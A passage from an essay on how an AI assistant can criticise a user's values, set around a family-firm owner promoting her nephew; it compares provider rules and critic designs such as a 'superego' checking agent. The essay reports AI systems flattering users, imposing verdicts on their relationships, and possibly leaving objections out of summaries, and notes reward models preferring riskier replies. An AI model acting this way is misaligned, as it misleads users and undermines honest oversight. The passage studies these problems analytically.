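These rates are low, but at 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would be 76,000. The risk also depends on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one type, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. The owner's question is partly about her family, so the higher figure may be closer to her case.

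Finding no distorted value judgements is only slightly reassuring, because Sharma and colleagues could detect one only if the user expressed regret or something similar in the same conversation. They stress that people can lose touch with their values for years without noticing.

The study is better evidence about users who want a verdict than about assistants that object uninvited. Where value judgements were at risk, users had nearly always asked for a ruling, with questions like "am I wrong?", and they rarely pushed back. The AI called people in the users' lives "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the users what to do. An AI got the safest rating on values if it helped users clarify their own and offered several perspectives without imposing a judgement. An assistant would probably qualify for that rating if it described how the nephew, the colleague and the customers might each see C1,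 but it might not if it told the owner she was being unfair, especially if she came back for a ruling on every promotion.

Keeping quiet can also be risky. Failing to challenge a misperception counted as moderate potential for distorting reality, so an assistant could be rated badly for leaving a false C3 alone. Writing whatever the user asks for has risks too. Some people sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

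Companies can't rely on users' ratings to find the right balance. Conversations with moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs-up than usual. Even a model trained to rate replies on how helpful, honest and harmless they are sometimes gave the riskier reply a higher score.

Sharma and colleagues warn that an AI which substitutes its own value judgements for the user's may disempower the user, even when the aim is to help. This is a strong argument against the assistant giving verdicts on C1, but a much weaker one against it giving the owner facts and other people's views. So there is a good case for keeping a few things outside her control. The assistant should correct C3 if the evidence is against it, tell her which of her lines it hasn't examined, and not withdraw an objection just because she is annoyed. She should decide whether C1 is right and how often to discuss it.

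The most useful of these may be for the assistant to tell her what it hasn't examined. One sentence is enough: "I've treated your promotion rule as settled and haven't checked it." She is then less likely to mistake silence for approval. Where a law forces an AI to leave information out, Kazeev and Phan similarly suggest that it omit as little as possible and disclose that the law affected the answer. People stop reading a notice they see every day, so it would be better to show it only when C1 affects the reply.

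### What providers let users change

OpenAI's current rules are close to this division but give the owner more control. Mowshowitz summarises the company's position as warning people about a mistake and then letting them make it. According to Newsroom America, models should also consider the circumstances of people affected by their work. This gives the assistant a reason to mention the colleague even though C1 to C4 don't.

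The rules are less helpful on hard cases. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't show what OpenAI wants when the answer is difficult. The Spec's example of something a user might regret is an angry email, which most people would probably regret. It is much less clear that the owner would regret promoting her nephew.

OpenAI restricts its own ability to compromise its models' objectivity more firmly than it restricts the user's. In March 2026, it described a commitment never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. Mowshowitz reports that the October rewrite left commitments of this kind unchanged. A user can override objectivity with an explicit instruction, and OpenAI reasons that requiring one keeps the change visible.

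That reasoning works for a single message, because someone who asks for one side of a debate knows what they are getting. But a custom instruction keeps affecting every reply after the user makes that explicit choice, and a year later the owner may have forgotten C4. A provider could occasionally show her the instruction and ask if she still wants it. The commitment also covers only OpenAI's own products, so it wouldn't bind the maker of the owner's personnel software.

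Other changes move the boundary in both directions. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that in October 2025 the company added a section on real-world ties at the root level, which nobody can override. The section discourages language that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant, so it partly protects the owner's relationships with her human critics. In August 2026 OpenAI also clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, which could help with C3. But the October 2026 rewrite moved the rule about controlling and reporting the side effects of a model's actions from the root level to the user level, which Mowshowitz regrets.

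Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution. This difference could affect what a user can predict. If candour is a ranked rule, the owner can look up who may override it. If it is a trait the company has trained into the model, she may have to test whether C4 suppresses it. However, a trained trait might also be harder to switch off by accident.

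### What each design would take from the owner

Besides relying on a provider's rules, people can change how they set up the critic. Each design below limits at least one of the owner's five powers over a critic (selection, pay, scope, dismissal and audience).

| Design | What she loses | What she keeps | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed floor under values she selects | Scope, on matters the floor covers | Selection of the rules above it, dismissal, audience | Someone else has to write the floor |
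| Second critic that doesn't see her profile | Scope, where her saved lines limit it | Everything else, including how she describes the case | It can't find conflicts between her values |
| Critic assigned at random | Selection | Dismissal, unless redraws are barred | She may get a worse critic |
| Reviews agreed in advance | Dismissal, until the review is over | Selection, audience | Time and repeated pressure |
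| Critic chosen by another person | Selection and dismissal, perhaps scope and audience | The decision | The other person's interests, loss of privacy |

None of them does much about pay, because the provider still earns money by keeping its customers happy.

### A fixed floor under values the user selects

Watson, Amer and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Constitutionally-Aligned Agentic Superego*, built a working prototype of this design for AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks. It works in four steps:

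1. The user selects one or more "constitutions", such as a vegan lifestyle or Jewish dietary law, and sets how strictly each applies on a scale from 1 to 5.
2. The agent draws up a plan.
3. A separate "superego" agent checks the plan against those constitutions and against a universal ethical floor that applies whatever the user has chosen.
4. If there is a problem, the superego blocks the plan, revises it or asks the user, before the agent does anything.

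Watson and colleagues report that the superego reduced harm scores by up to 98.3% on standard tests. With Claude Sonnet 4, it refused all the harmful tasks in AgentHarm, a benchmark for agents. These are good results for preventing harmful actions, but the tests don't measure whether the system can criticise a user's values.

In the family firm it might do the opposite. If the owner writes a constitution that contains C1 and sets it to 5, and her assistant then plans to advertise the post to everyone on equal terms, the superego should block the plan. Unlike Freud's superego, which judges the person who has it, this one judges the assistant by the owner's values. She can't change the floor, but a lawful promotion would probably be allowed under it.

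The design could still support criticism if the floor contained rules about candour, such as requiring the assistant to correct factual errors and disclose what it hasn't examined. A second agent could check each reply against those rules before the owner sees it. She would wait longer for replies, and someone would have to write the floor. A short floor about facts and disclosure should cause less disagreement than a long one about fairness at work.

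### A second critic that does not see the profile

The owner's main assistant keeps C1 to C4, and a second one gets only a description of the decision. If that description is just "How should I announce my nephew's promotion?", the second assistant will probably take the promotion for granted too. A better description would include the job requirements and the records of both candidates, labelled A and B, and ask whom the firm should promote and who might object.

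The owner should read the second critic's reply in full. If her main assistant summarised the reply, C4 could lead the assistant to leave out the part about C1.

The evidence for this design is indirect. A profile that fits the question makes models somewhat more likely to agree when they shouldn't. Hiding the profile should remove that part of the problem, but not the flattery that models show without one. The owner could also compare the two replies. If only the second mentions the colleague, her settings may explain the difference, although replies also vary by chance.

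The drawback is that the second critic has no information about her belief in C2 (the ablest candidate should get the promotion). It therefore can't point out that C1 and C2 conflict and has to rely on external criticism. It may also raise objections she answered years ago. It works better alongside the main assistant than in place of it.

### A critic assigned at random

A service could keep several models from different companies and pick one at random for each important decision, without letting the owner choose. If she were equally likely to get the invented neutral critic or the friendly one, she would hear objections to 55% of unsound plans (the average of their 80% and 30%) and 11% of sound ones (the average of 20% and 2%).

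If 30% of her plans are unsound, then out of 1,000 plans the critic would be silent about 135 unsound ones and 623 sound ones. A plan the critic was silent about would have about an 18% chance of being unsound, compared with 23% if she always picked the friendly critic.

This gain disappears if she can draw again. Suppose that after an objection she gets one more random draw and goes ahead if the second critic is silent. An unsound plan is stopped only if both critics object, which happens about 30% of the time (0.55 × 0.55). About 209 unsound plans and 692 sound ones would pass, which brings the risk back to 23%. So random assignment needs a rule against redraws, and the rule has to cover other products, since she could open a different app.

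Choosing the critic at random can also lead her to ignore an objection she would otherwise have listened to. She had promised her sister the job and would back out only if the risk was at least 75%. An objection from a critic she can't identify puts the risk at about 68%, so she would go ahead. The service could avoid this by telling her afterwards which critic she had and how often it objects. If she learned it was the friendly one, she would put the risk at 87% and back out.

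The Gujarat results can't show what random assignment would achieve alone, because the researchers made three other changes with it.

### Reviews the user agrees to in advance

Before any post becomes vacant, the owner could agree to a yearly review of C1 to C4, with C4 suspended for an hour while it takes place. The assistant would bring a list of the year's promotions, showing who else had applied, what the owner had expected and how each promotion turned out. It would argue for and against each of C1 to C4, and she would then keep, change or delete it and write down why.

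People who think an assistant shouldn't argue uninvited have little reason to object, because she invited the argument. Judging by the eight-week political experiment, an hour on C1 would affect her far more than a sentence at the end of each letter.

That influence is also the main risk. Suppose each review has a 10% chance of talking her out of a value that she would have been right to keep. After ten yearly reviews, the chance that this has happened at least once is

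1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

The 10% figure is invented, and she could change her mind back, but frequent reviews could wear down a good value as well as a bad one. That is a reason to hold reviews rarely, have the assistant argue both sides, and apply a change to C1 only if she still agrees with it a month later.

The review is also hard to make binding, because her later instructions override her earlier ones. She could cancel the review as soon as it became uncomfortable. To prevent that, the product would need a setting that delays any cancellation until after the next review.

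### A critic chosen by another person

The owner could let the candidates for the post choose an assistant and write its instructions. It would receive the job requirements and any records the candidates agreed to share, and it would report to both her and them. She would no longer control the assistant's selection or dismissal, its audience, or part of its scope, but she would still make the decision. Of the five designs, only this one gives the colleague a say, which fits LaCroix's point about people whom a system affects but isn't accountable to.

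The person who chooses the critic may have interests too. The colleague wants the job, and the sister to whom the owner promised it wants the colleague not to get it. Team B showed that the choice of critics can determine the conclusion in advance. Someone with no stake in the job, such as a retired manager, might choose better but would know less about the people involved. Candidates may also object to having their records in a report that their rivals will read.

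The owner might ignore the critic's report, as senior members did in the South Korean group experiment when an AI posted a junior's objections. Someone who doesn't depend on the owner for promotion should probably present the report under their own name and be ready to defend it.

A court imposed audits on the plants in Gujarat, but nobody is likely to order the owner of a private firm to accept a critic of her values, so she would have to give up these powers herself. This would be easiest before the next post falls vacant, when she doesn't yet know which relative will want it.
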